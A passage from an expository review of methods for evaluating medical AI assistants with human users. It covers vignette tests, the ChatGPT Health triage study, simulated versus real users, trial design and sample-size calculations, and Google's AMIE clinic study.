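where *f* is how often right advice leads to a right decision, and *r* is how often the user decides correctly despite wrong advice. Suppose that *a* is 74% and users follow all the right advice, so that *f* is 1. To be right 90% of the time, they would also have to decide correctly in 62% of the cases the model got wrong. Laypeople seldom do that well even without bad advice. A vignette test can therefore make a good result with people very unlikely, but it can't show that one is likely, because it doesn't measure *f*.

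Vignette tests may predict users' decisions better when the model receives the whole case. In the German trial by Kopka and colleagues, the model did receive the whole case, and people got worse at recognising self-care cases with ChatGPT's answers and better with Ada's. Both results are what one would expect from the review's averages for language models and symptom checkers.

### The ChatGPT Health test

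The widely reported finding that ChatGPT Health underestimated 51.6% of emergencies comes from a vignette test, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They varied details such as the patient's race and sex in 16 ways, producing 960 responses from the 60 vignettes. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of care. On vignettes with a single correct level, it was least accurate when that level was the most or least urgent.

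| Right level of care | Correct responses |
|---|---|
| Stay at home | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 48.4% |

The 51.6% emergency figure comes from only four vignettes about two patients, one with asthma and one with diabetic ketoacidosis. ChatGPT Health got 33 of 64 responses wrong, and 28 of those errors were about the asthma patient. When Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, it missed none in 128 responses. The results show a serious weakness in judging two illnesses that can get worse quickly, but they don't show that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies.

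OpenAI told Pulse Today, a British news site for doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real use would probably be no safer, because people leave out symptoms that the vignettes included. But they instructed the model not to ask follow-up questions, which might have recovered some of the missing facts.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* now includes a closer check of that objection. The researchers gave six other models a basic version of all 60 vignettes, either in the original wording or rewritten as a patient might put it, and asked for either a multiple-choice letter or a free-text answer.

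| Wording and answer | Right level, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Patient's, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Original, free answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's, free answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The same researchers had found a 6.4-point gain from natural conditions with their own cases, but it did not recur with the original vignettes. Putting those vignettes in the patient's wording and letting the models answer freely lowered accuracy by about three points. But the higher error rate for emergencies came partly from the scoring. In the ketoacidosis case without laboratory results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high. The language models that marked the answers often scored this advice as "within 24–48 hours".

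Across all the vignettes, 60% of the free answers made the advice to seek more urgent care depend on something the patient still had to check or report. A test that stops after one message can't show what would happen next. The physician who reviewed a sample of the answers rated 20 of 23 as safe. But a conditional answer leaves the last step to the user, who may have no ketone strips or may overlook the condition.

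### Simulated users in the Oxford trial

Bean and colleagues also repeated their trial with GPT-4o simulating the users. They told it to act as if it had no medical knowledge, invent no symptoms, use everyday language and keep messages short. In each conversation, it received a vignette, consulted one of the three models and answered the trial's two questions. They ran each combination of model and case ten times, for a total of 300 conversations.

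The simulated users chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with less than 44.2% and less than 34.5% for people. The models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, so the simulation reproduced some of the gap between the models alone and the users they advised. A developer who relied on the simulation would have expected nearly twice as many users to name a relevant condition as did.

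To see whether the simulation at least showed which cases people would find hard, Bean and colleagues fitted a straight line for each model:

people's score on a case = constant + slope × simulated users' score.

| Model consulted | Slope for disposition | Slope for conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

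A slope of 0.33 means if simulated users score 30 points higher on one case than on another, people score about 10 points higher on average. A slope of zero means the simulated score does not help predict how people will do. For conditions, all three slopes are close enough to zero that the difference could be chance. For dispositions, only the slope for GPT-4o is clearly above zero.

The small slopes for disposition make the simulation look somewhat worse than it was. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated users chose the right disposition or none did. If people scored 60% on every case where simulated users scored 100%, and 30% on every case where simulated users scored 0%, the slope would be only 0.3, even though the simulation would have separated the easy cases from the hard ones perfectly.

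How closely the cases follow the line is a better guide. If the ranges in the table are ordinary 95% confidence intervals from ten cases each, the simulated scores account for roughly 54% of the variation in people's dispositions with GPT-4o, 40% with Llama 3 and 16% with Command R+. For GPT-4o, that is a stronger relationship than the paper's phrase "weakly predictive" suggests, though ten cases are too few to establish it firmly. The relationship may also exist only because some cases are easier for everyone, whatever happens in the conversation.

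Because the results are all-or-nothing, repeating a simulated conversation also adds little information. Bean and colleagues give a margin of error of 5.6 percentage points for the 57.3%, which treats the 300 conversations as independent. For predicting results on new cases, they provide little more information than 30 independent conversations would, and the margin would be about 18 points.

### How simulated users differ from people

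Simulated users did better than the Oxford participants even though both had read the whole vignette. A language model processes the full text every time it writes a message, while a person may skim it, forget a detail or get tired of typing. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) names oversharing and too little variety as the most common problems with simulated patients. *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (2026) found that several models played patients who were polite, well organised and medically coherent. Such a patient gives an assistant most of what it needs without being asked.

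Realistic dialogue is not enough to show that a simulated patient behaves like a real one. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared patients played by models with transcripts of people trained to act as patients with respiratory complaints. The clinical content was similar, but the models used fewer hesitations and filler words. The people were also acting, so even a close match would not show that either resembled someone who is ill.

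The largest direct comparison of simulated users with people tested customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulators brought the same 165 airline and shopping problems to the same assistant. The assistant solved 63.6% of the problems with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. People wrote short messages 29% of the time and polite ones 15% of the time, compared with 1% and 49% for GPT-4o as a simulated user. Simulators also tended to give names, order numbers and dates at the start, where a person might just ask for help with a return.

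More capable models were not reliably better at imitating users. An instruction based on the study's findings made GPT-5-mini more like people in some respects but lowered its overall resemblance from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

*Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users made assistants look too good on moderately hard tasks and too poor on the hardest ones. With American participants, the assistants succeeded on 39.0% of the moderately hard tasks and 30.8% of the hardest, a much smaller gap than with simulated users. A developer therefore can't correct a simulated result by subtracting a fixed number of points.

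Training a simulator on real conversations helps more. *ChatBench* (2025) collected conversations in which people answered test questions with an AI's help. Before training, the simulator could not reproduce people's mistakes and greatly overestimated their accuracy. The researchers then trained it on the conversations about 237 questions and tested it on the other 159. Its predictions of people's accuracy correlated with the real results at 0.63 when they used GPT-4o and 0.65 when they used a small Llama model. The predictions therefore accounted for about 40% of the variation. But the training data included conversations with both assistants, so the test doesn't show how well the simulator would predict results with a new one.

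### Making simulated patients withhold, misremember or resist

Other researchers have tried to make simulated patients less helpful. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) builds on PatientSim, whose patients differ in memory, confusion, personality and command of the language. It adds patients who describe their symptoms vaguely. *VeriSim* (2026) adds similar communication problems, and evaluators rated its patients' realism at 4.05 out of 5. That rating doesn't show that the simulated patients leave out the same facts as often as real patients do.

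*MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) measured the effect of each patient behaviour separately. Claude Opus 4.5 played the patient in 85 cases, and five other models questioned it and then made a diagnosis. Every patient had a list of 8 to 16 facts and a script for how to handle them. In one case of vertigo, the withholding patient hid nine of 15 facts, including that moving the head set off the dizziness. To learn these facts, the model had to ask directly, explain why the answer mattered and reassure the patient.

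With cooperative patients, the five models were right in 78.8% of cases on average.

| Patient's behaviour | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Speaks incoherently | +2.4 |
| Is vague | +0.7 |
| Contradicts themselves occasionally | −3.1 |
| Tries to control the conversation | −8.2 |
| Withholds facts | −9.9 |
| Fabricates symptoms | −22.4 |

Fabrication did the most damage and was the only behaviour with a statistically significant effect on all five models. Asking more questions helped models recover withheld facts but didn't protect them against false ones. But ordinary users are probably much more likely to leave something out than to invent a symptom, so the smaller loss from withholding may matter more in practice.

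The lack of harm from incoherent speech is weak evidence about real users, because the incoherent simulated patients rambled and so revealed slightly more of their facts than cooperative ones. Someone who types only "bad stomach pains" is both unclear and brief, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test patients like this.

A developer who just tells a model to simulate an uncooperative patient may still get a cooperative one. In a pilot test with nine required behaviours, such as concealing night sweats at first, Claude Opus 4.5 showed all nine. GPT-5.1 showed two and otherwise acted like a slightly reserved but cooperative patient.

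Luo and colleagues chose how often and how strongly each behaviour occurred, and did not check their simulated patients against real ones. They also kept only cases that at least one of the five models had solved with a cooperative patient. Their results show how a model handles a given behaviour, but not how often that behaviour would occur in use. The model being tested gave the diagnosis, so the benchmark can't measure output loss.

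### What the cheaper tests are good for

Tests that don't involve people are well suited to finding gross failures. ChatGPT Health can show a banner with a crisis line to people who mention suicidal thoughts. In one of Ramaswamy and colleagues' scenarios, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the scenario gave only symptoms, but in none when it also included normal test results. Researchers don't need a human trial to recognize this fault, and a trial with ten cases would probably have missed it.

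A simulated conversation can expose similar faults in questioning. One simulated patient in MedDialBench had a dangerous reaction to an antipsychotic drug but described symptoms that suggested meningitis. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about medicines and found the cause, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never asked. A developer can correct such an omission before patients use the model. *MedPI* (2026), another benchmark with simulated patients, recommends using the benchmark for this kind of stress test, not as grounds for endorsing a model for clinical use.

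Developers can also use simulated users to choose which versions to put into a human trial, since a ranking can be right even if every score is too high. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites an earlier study in which simulators ranked assistants much as people did, but only for mathematics tutoring and document writing. For medical advice, the ranking could be wrong when a developer is testing a change such as where the assistant places its questions. In Google's interviews about assistants that ask questions, most people overlooked questions placed in or after a long answer. A simulated user processes the whole message and would probably answer those questions, so it might rate that layout as highly as one that people find much easier to use.

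Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare assistants on a broad set of tasks, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. They also advise evaluating a simulator on different human conversations from those used to improve it. For advice tasks, the evaluation should measure how often the simulator's first message lacks a decisive fact, how often its final answer omits a correct suggestion, and how much its answers to the same case vary.

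Researchers could use the 1,800 public conversations from the Oxford trial to test a simulated user. They could train the simulator on the conversations with GPT-4o and Llama 3, then check whether it predicts what Command R+'s users typed and decided. But users of all three models did about equally badly, so a simulator could pass this test by predicting the same poor result for everyone. Developers should rely on a simulator in place of a human trial only if it has also correctly predicted, for several pairs of assistants, which one would help people more.

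## How to design and read a trial of people using an assistant

Most of what a trial can show depends on choices researchers make before it begins. A reader can judge a finished trial by going through those choices in the order the researchers made them.

### State the decision

The right comparison group depends on the decision the trial is meant to inform. A health service considering an assistant needs to know whether people decide better with it than with what they use now, while a developer choosing between two versions can compare them directly, without a group that has no assistant. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends specifying in advance a single primary outcome suited to the decision, along with the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

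Sometimes an assistant only has to be no worse than the present service, perhaps because it is cheaper or available at night. A trial that finds no significant difference doesn't show that the assistant meets this standard. In the Oxford trial, Bean and colleagues collected 600 responses per group, which leaves a margin of error of about six percentage points on the difference in how often two groups chose the correct disposition. The models could have made users' choices a few points better or worse without the trial detecting it. If an assistant and web search were equally good, a trial would need about 1,550 responses per group to have an 80% chance of showing that the assistant is less than 5 points worse.

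### Choose the cases and build the answer key

The cases should resemble the requests the assistant will receive. Emergencies are rare among real requests, so a representative set of 50 might contain only one or two. Researchers can include more emergencies, report results separately for each level of urgency, and weight the overall result by how often each level occurs in real requests.

Trial designers shouldn't choose cases based on how badly the model does on them. *CentaurEval* (2025) tested programmers working with AI on tasks that AI alone almost never solved. In its software development track, people solved 20% of the tasks alone and 30% with AI. People with AI did better than either did alone, but the choice of tasks had excluded most cases in which a person could spoil a correct answer from the AI.

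Bean and colleagues wrote new cases, so that they could not have been in the models' training data, and picked illnesses whose symptoms people can describe without medical terms. But doctors had already chosen the facts, so the trial left out part of the "preformulation gap" that *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes. Researchers could get closer to real use by showing participants a short film of someone living through the illness, so that they have to describe it in their own words.

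Experts who didn't write the cases should supply the answer key, each working alone and before seeing any model's reply. Case writers know which answer they intended, so they may not notice that the text supports another. Bean and colleagues used separate doctors to list the relevant conditions but not to set the dispositions.

Experts will disagree on some cases. Dropping these cases makes the trial easier than real life, so it is better to keep them and report them separately. The disagreement also shows how high a score is realistic. If individual doctors match the majority's answer 85% of the time, nobody should expect 95% from an assistant's users. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* registers a trial with such a benchmark, in which 6,360 members of the public each judged one of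 48 vignettes and 33 physicians judged the same set.

### Separate the two losses with four cells

A trial that only compares the model's scores with its users' scores can measure the team gap, but not how much of it is input loss and how much is output loss. To separate the two, researchers can vary what the model receives (the full case or the user's own words) and who gives the final answer (the model or the user). This gives four combinations, shown here with invented scores.

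| | Model gives the answer | User gives the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model receives the full case | 90% | 55% |
| Model receives the user's own words | 70% | 45% |

Only the right-hand column needs separate groups of participants. Researchers can fill the cells as follows:

1. **Full case, model answers.** Send the model each vignette with the trial's question, many times over.
2. **Own words, user answers.** Have a random half of the participants read a vignette, describe it to the assistant however they like, and decide.
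3. **Own words, model answers.** When one of those conversations ends, copy it and ask the model, in the copy, the question that the user has to answer. The user never sees the reply.
4. **Full case, user answers.** Give the other half of the participants an assistant that has already received the vignette, and tell them so. They talk to it and decide.

The team gap in the table is 90 − 45 = 45 points, and it can be split in two ways. In the left column, the model loses 20 points when it has to rely on what users typed, and in the bottom row, users' answers score another 25 points below the model's. Alternatively, users whose model has the full case score 35 points below it, and they lose only 10 more when they have to describe the case themselves.

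The two routes differ because the factors interact. The size of the interaction is

(90 − 70) − (55 − 45) = 10 points.

So a developer would gain users only 10 points by supplying every missing fact and 25 by getting them to adopt the model's verdict, but 45 by doing both.

An interaction like this doesn't mean that users treated the advice differently in the two groups. Suppose that in both groups they decide correctly 60% of the time when the model's verdict is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong. Their scores are then

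0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 55% with the full case

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 45% with their own words,

exactly as in the table. If users with the full case had scored 65% instead, the interaction would be zero, but their behaviour would have changed. They would have had to follow about 71% of the right verdicts instead of 60%. Researchers should therefore report how often users followed right and wrong verdicts as well as the differences in points.

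The model's verdict at the end of a conversation may also differ from what it told the user. *ChatBench*, in which people answered test questions with a model's help, examined more than 300 conversations in which the user ended up wrong on a question that GPT-4o always answered correctly alone. GPT-4o had given the right answer in 36% of them, a wrong one in 21%, and no clear answer in 43%. If asked for a verdict at the end of those unclear conversations, GPT-4o might often have been right. The table would then count the failure as the user's, although the user never received the advice. Raters should therefore also record what the model recommended to the user, so that output loss covers only advice the user could have followed.

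A user's questions can lead a model to a wrong answer even when it has every fact. To check for this, researchers can ask for the model's verdict at the end of the full-case conversations too. If the model is right 84% of the time after these conversations and 90% of the time when it receives the vignette alone, the conversation lowered its accuracy by 6 percentage points.

All four cells need the same question and the same form of answer. In *ChatBench*, users' scores differed from the models' scores by 21 points on average when the models could reply only with a letter, but by 10 points when the models could answer freely, so about half of the apparent difference came from the format. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* reaches the same conclusion from triage tests.

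Bean and colleagues collected data for two of the cells and approximated a third by checking whether the model had mentioned a relevant condition. No group in their trial used a model that had received the full case, so nobody can calculate the interaction from their data.

### Choose what the control group may use

The Oxford control group used its usual sources at a time when few searches returned an AI-written summary. Web search now often puts an AI-written answer above the links, so a control group that uses its usual sources gets AI advice too. A trial can no longer use such a group to measure what happens without AI.

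The right control depends on the decision.

| The control group uses | The comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Its usual sources, including AI answers in search | Whether offering this assistant improves on what people do now |
| Search without AI answers, or a fixed list of websites | What the assistant adds to ordinary information |
| Nothing | What the assistant adds to people's own knowledge |
| The current version of the assistant | Whether the new version is better |

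*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI helps people with dangerous chemistry and biology, suggests keeping the control group off certain search engines or websites. It also warns that in studies longer than one sitting, participants may use AI tools after hours. Restrictions make sense in a trial meant to measure what AI adds. A health service deciding whether to launch an assistant would learn little from a trial with such restrictions, because its patients will see AI answers in their searches either way.

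Unnoticed AI use in the control group makes an assistant look less useful than it is. Suppose the assistant raises correct decisions by 10 percentage points compared with no AI, but 30% of the control group gets equally good advice from AI summaries. The measured difference falls to 7 points, and the trial needs about twice as many people to detect it. Researchers should record which sources people in every group used. They should still compare the groups as assigned, a method called intention to treat, because people who choose to ignore an assistant may differ from those who use it.

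*Principles and Guidelines* recommends giving both groups the same interface, with the AI features disabled for the control group, which helps isolate the model's contribution. But Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, argue for scenarios that resemble real use, and people at home don't use a chatbot interface with the chatbot disabled. A trial meant to inform whether to launch a product should also test the product's layout. An identical interface is more useful for comparing two models.

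Researchers also have to decide whether participants should answer once before they get help, as the Huazhong trial required. A first answer lets researchers see whose answers the assistant improved and whose it made worse. In *ChatBench*, 54% of wrong first answers became right with a model's help, and 10% of right ones became wrong. But answering first can change how people use the assistant. In the same study, GPT-4o alone beat a small Llama model by 25 points. People using GPT-4o beat people using Llama by 9 points when they went straight to the model and by 5 when they had answered first. If real users will go straight to the assistant, participants should too.

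### Work out how many people and how many cases

Suppose that 45% of the control group's decisions are right and that a rise to 55% would justify launching the assistant. The number of responses needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With 0.45 and 0.55, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.495 / 0.01, or about 390 responses per group.

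This assumes that every response comes from a different person. Someone who handles one case well is likelier to handle the next one well, so a second response from the same person adds less information than a response from someone new. With m responses per person and a correlation of r between them, the required number of responses rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r.

If each person gives two responses and the correlation between them is 0.2, the factor is 1.2, and each group needs about 470 responses from 235 people. That takes more responses but fewer people than collecting one response from each person. The published comparisons in the Oxford trial treated all 600 responses in a group as independent. If the correlation in that trial was 0.2, the margins of error should be up to a tenth wider, but the finding that model users named fewer relevant conditions would still hold.

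*Principles and Guidelines* recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% for new claims about AI, instead of the usual 5%. This raises the number of responses needed from 470 to about 790. The stricter threshold reduces the risk of false positives in a young field, but small research teams may not be able to afford the larger trial. It also suggests planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when nobody knows what effect to expect. For success rates near 50%, that is 15 to 20 points, which is optimistic for an advice task. A trial just large enough to detect 15 points at the 5% level would miss a true difference of 10 points more than half the time.

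Comparing effects between groups of users takes many more people than measuring the average effect. Testing whether an assistant helps older people less than younger ones takes roughly four times as many, if the difference between the age groups is as large as the average effect. The interaction in the four-cell design needs fewer people, because measuring the model's score on the full cases precisely takes almost no effort, and each ordinary conversation supplies both a verdict from the model and an answer from the user. With the invented scores, about 390 conversations in each of the two groups would detect the 10-point interaction, before allowing for repeated responses.

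These calculations cover uncertainty about people but not about cases. An assistant may help a lot with gallstones and do harm with headaches, and a trial with ten vignettes has only ten such effects to average, however many people take part. If the effect varies from case to case with a standard deviation of t, the standard error of the average effect on new cases is

√(t² / number of cases + 0.495 / responses per group).

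Suppose t is 15 points. With ten cases and an unlimited number of people, the second term vanishes, but the 95% margin of error is still about 9 points either way. With 48 cases and 390 responses per group, it is about 8. A modest trial with 48 cases therefore gives a more precise estimate for new cases than an enormous one with ten. This assumes that the researchers drew the cases at random from those the assistant will face. If they picked only common illnesses, as in the Oxford trial, adding more common illnesses won't show what happens with rare ones.

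### Decide what counts as a good result

Accuracy treats all errors alike, so researchers should count decisions for too little care separately from decisions for too much. Here are invented results for 100 decisions in each group:

| | Right | Too little care | Too much care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 68 | 12 | 20 |
| Assisted users | 58 | 8 | 34 |

The assistant lowers accuracy by 10 points, with four fewer decisions for too little care and 14 more for too much. It is still better overall if choosing too little care does more than 3.5 times (14/4) as much harm as choosing too much. Clinicians and patients should agree on the relative harm of the two errors before anyone sees the results. Publishing a separate count for each error lets readers who disagree apply their own ratio. A finer analysis would also weigh how far off each decision was, since choosing the emergency department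 when the case calls for an ambulance is a smaller error than staying at home.

When participants name possible causes, the same limit on how many can be listed should apply to every participant and to the model when it answers alone. Participants in the Huazhong trial could list up to three, ranked by likelihood. Researchers can then report how often the first entry was right and how often any of the three was.

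The scoring rule can affect a trial's results more than the assistant does. *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (2025) includes an invented study of surgical advice in which an answer counts as wrong if any part of it is incorrect. The Oxford trial accepted any list with at least one relevant entry. The three-suggestion list in the earlier calculation would pass about 71% of the time under the Oxford rule but only 4% of the time under the strict one. The strict rule suits advice about a single treatment, but it would penalise a sensible list of possible diagnoses.

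A trial should report the share of decisions that were both confident and wrong, as well as average confidence. Time is worth measuring too, since an assistant that matches web search in half the time may be worth having.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose further measures, including how often users revise their work, whether they later follow the AI's suggestions and whether they regret their decision. They criticise existing tests for assuming a "universal" user and for judging a model's words without measuring their effect on anyone. An average can hide harm to people who read poorly or have never used a chatbot. Researchers should name in advance the groups they will compare, because anyone who checks 20 groups afterwards will probably find a difference by chance.

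### Recruit people who will try, and count those who leave

To encourage effort, *ChatBench* paid participants $5.00 for the whole task plus $0.10 for each correct answer, and warned them that it would flag conversations in which they made little effort. A bonus for correct answers also rewards people for secretly consulting another source. The bonus should be the same in every group.

Researchers could test whether low pay explains part of a team gap, as critics might suspect of the Oxford trial, by assigning the size of the bonus at random. If the gap is 40 points with a small bonus and 38 with a large one, low pay probably isn't the main cause. If the gap falls to 20 with the large bonus, researchers can't infer much about people with a real illness from poorly paid volunteers.

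Removing careless participants can bias a trial if the exclusion rule differs between groups. The Huazhong trial excluded anyone who finished in under 180 seconds with a search engine or under 360 seconds with the model. Talking to a model may take longer, but a hasty person who finished in 300 seconds would be kept in the search group and excluded from the model group. The model group could then look better only because its remaining participants were more patient. The trial also excluded answers such as "don't know", which people may give because an assistant failed to help them. It is safer to apply the same rule to everyone, using checks that participants complete before they learn their group.

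Drop-out can change the result even if equal numbers leave each group. Suppose 400 people join each group and 20 leave each. Among those who finish, 55% of the assisted users and 45% of the control group decide correctly. If all the missing assisted users would have been wrong and all the missing controls right, the shares for everyone who joined are 52.25% and 47.75%, and the difference shrinks from 10 points to 4.5. This assumption is extreme, but a difference that remains under it is hard to attribute to drop-out.

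A trial also needs a rule for technical failures. Bean and colleagues replaced people whose model failed to reply, which is reasonable in a study of what models can contribute when they work. In a trial of a product, those people should stay in the analysis, because users will experience such failures too.

### Register the plan and score blind

Before recruiting, researchers should publish the primary outcome, the answer key's rules, the exclusions and the analysis in a public registry. They can still change the plan if they disclose the change. When technical problems disrupted the Oxford trial, for example, Bean and colleagues collected 600 responses per group instead of aiming for exactly 300 people per group with two responses each. They reported the change and the reason for it.

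A program can score multiple-choice answers, but people have to judge free text. They should not know which group an answer came from, so someone else should first remove any mention of the assistant and shuffle the answers. Two people should mark a sample independently to show how far they agree.

A language model can do much of the marking if people check it, but preferably not the same model that gave the advice. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), which scores triage tools on their diagnoses and summaries as well as on urgency, GPT-5.2 ran one of the tools, simulated its patients and served as a judge. Such a judge may share the tool's mistakes and mark them as correct. The study had two useful safeguards. People also scored the tools on the same scorecard, and one version of the judge had reference answers from clinicians.

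### Plan for the model to be replaced

The Oxford trial was published more than a year after its data collection ended. Researchers can't avoid such delays entirely, but they can design a trial that they or others can quickly repeat with a new model.

Researchers should use one exact version of the model throughout the trial and save its settings, its hidden instructions and every conversation. If the developer changes the model anyway, the researchers should analyse the responses from before and after the change separately. Later rounds need the same software, scoring rules and recruitment method, as well as some unpublished cases, since new models may have trained on the published ones.

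Each round also needs a new control group, because search engines change and people get more used to AI. Including one model with downloadable weights, such as Llama 3, helps because researchers can run it unchanged for years. If users of a new model score 12 points higher than users of the old one did two years earlier, but users of the unchanged model also score 5 points higher than before, then about 7 points of the gain come from the new model and the rest from changes in the participants or their circumstances.

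Researchers can test the new model on the full cases within a day, and a preliminary run with simulated users can expose obvious faults. Researchers need new participants for the conditions that involve conversation, because a new model will ask different questions and get different answers.

### Report the trial, and read other reports

CHART, the best-known checklist for research on medical chatbots, does not cover trials of people using an assistant. Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) present the checklist, which has 12 items with 39 parts, in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*. They developed it after reviewing 137 studies, fewer than 40% of which reported basic details such as when the researchers questioned the chatbot. The items include the model's version, the prompts, the full replies, the standard for a correct answer and whether the graders knew which chatbot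 they were judging.

CHART is for studies that put questions to a chatbot and evaluate its answers. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* followed CHART and enrolled no patients. Huo and colleagues say that CHART does not apply to randomized trials, and they plan versions for other designs. Until those exist, they advise researchers to combine CHART with the guideline for their type of study, which for a trial is CONSORT. *Principles and Guidelines* also describes CONSORT-AI, an extension that adds 14 items on matters such as the AI's version and how people interact with it. None of these lists includes an item on filling the four cells, so a report could satisfy all of them and still leave the cause of a team gap unknown.

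Researchers also disagree about whether the model's score alone should matter. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) criticises judging AI by whether it beats people at separate tasks. *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents, describes a related proposal by Haupt and Brynjolfsson for "centaur evaluations", which score people and AI on tasks they solve together. A joint score is the right primary outcome for an assistant, because the user makes the decision. A trial still needs the model-alone score, because the joint score can't show whether a poor result comes from a weak model, missing facts or unused advice.

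*Principles and Guidelines* acknowledges that it has not been tested, and nobody knows whether following all 33 guidelines improves research. Its most useful tool for a reader is a template for claims, which includes the participants, the task, the AI they could use, the size of the effect, the comparison and the period. Stated this way, the Oxford trial's main finding is much narrower than most headlines. Among UK adults on a survey website who acted out ten written cases in autumn 2024, being assigned one of three language models instead of their usual sources multiplied the odds of naming a relevant condition by 0.57 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.69). Any claim about newer models, other illnesses or people who are actually ill needs further evidence.

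## What trials with real patients add

Most participants in the trials described so far were given a written description of an illness. Since 2025, researchers have also tested chatbots with patients waiting to see a doctor about their own illnesses. These studies are much closer to ordinary use, but none measures the team gap.

### When the illness is the user's own

Patients have no vignette to reread, so they rely on memory, and what they want to discuss may differ from what they told the clinic. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google chatbot, on patients at a Boston clinic. Two patients had to drop out when the conversation turned to pregnancy or mental health, which the study excluded. In both cases, the clinic had recorded a different reason for the visit from the one the patient wanted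 to discuss.

Unlike actors, patients also have reasons to withhold information. Fewer than half of the clinic's patients felt AMIE would keep their information confidential, or found it honest and trustworthy. Actors in earlier simulations had trusted it more. Someone who doubts that a chatbot is private may not mention a drinking habit or an old diagnosis, though the study didn't measure whether anyone did this.

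It also takes time to find out what was wrong with a patient. Brodeur and colleagues waited eight weeks and then read each patient's chart to establish the final diagnosis. For 52 of the 98 patients they analysed, no test had confirmed the diagnosis. Many minor illnesses clear up before anyone finds the cause.

A real illness doesn't come with a complete written description, so researchers can't calculate a model-alone score as they do with vignettes. The closest substitute is the medical record after the appointment. But the record includes examination findings and test results that the patient could not have typed, so a model may do better with the record than with the patient's description even if the patient described the illness well.

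### Google's clinic study

The study ran at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center from April to November 2025. Patients who had booked an urgent appointment had a text chat with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about their symptoms and history, summarised what it had understood so that they could correct it, and listed possible diagnoses to raise with the doctor. The doctor, who was meant to get the transcript and a summary before the appointment, made the decisions about care. Of the 100 patients who completed a conversation, 98 kept the appointment. Every patient used AMIE, so the study had no comparison group.

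A physician watched each conversation live, with instructions to stop it if the patient seemed likely to come to harm. None had to be stopped, but with only 100 conversations, the true rate of such events could still be about 3%. Clinic staff had also screened out anyone who needed emergency care, so the study can't show whether AMIE would recognise an emergency like the student's headache.

The watching physicians did step in on smaller matters. Brodeur and colleagues' preprint (March 2026) reports three remarks to patients. One checked symptoms that might have meant an emergency, one explained when to seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, October 2026) says physicians corrected or added to as many as six conversations. The physician also spoke to every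 patient afterwards to clear up any errors, so nobody had to act on AMIE's list alone.

AMIE's list of up to seven suggestions included the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 88 of the 98 patients (90%). The diagnosis was among the first three suggestions for 75% of patients and came first for 56%. By the earlier calculation, patients choosing from the first three would be right more often than the first suggestion alone only if they picked the right entry more than three quarters of the time it was there.

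The 90% may also be too high, because AMIE may have influenced the diagnoses it was scored against. Doctors had apparently read AMIE's list before at least 44 of the appointments, and where no test determined the final diagnosis, it often rested on the doctor's judgment. AMIE did score somewhat higher in the cases without a test, but the difference could be due to chance, or illnesses that need no test may be easier to diagnose.

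Other physicians compared AMIE's lists of diagnoses with the doctors' without being told which was which. They judged the two equal for 67 patients, preferred the doctor's for 18 and preferred AMIE's for 13. They found the doctors' plans for tests and treatment more practical and more cost-effective than AMIE's. But the doctors had far more information. They could examine the patient and read the medical record, and many also had AMIE's transcript, so the study in effect compared AMIE alone with doctors who had AMIE's help.

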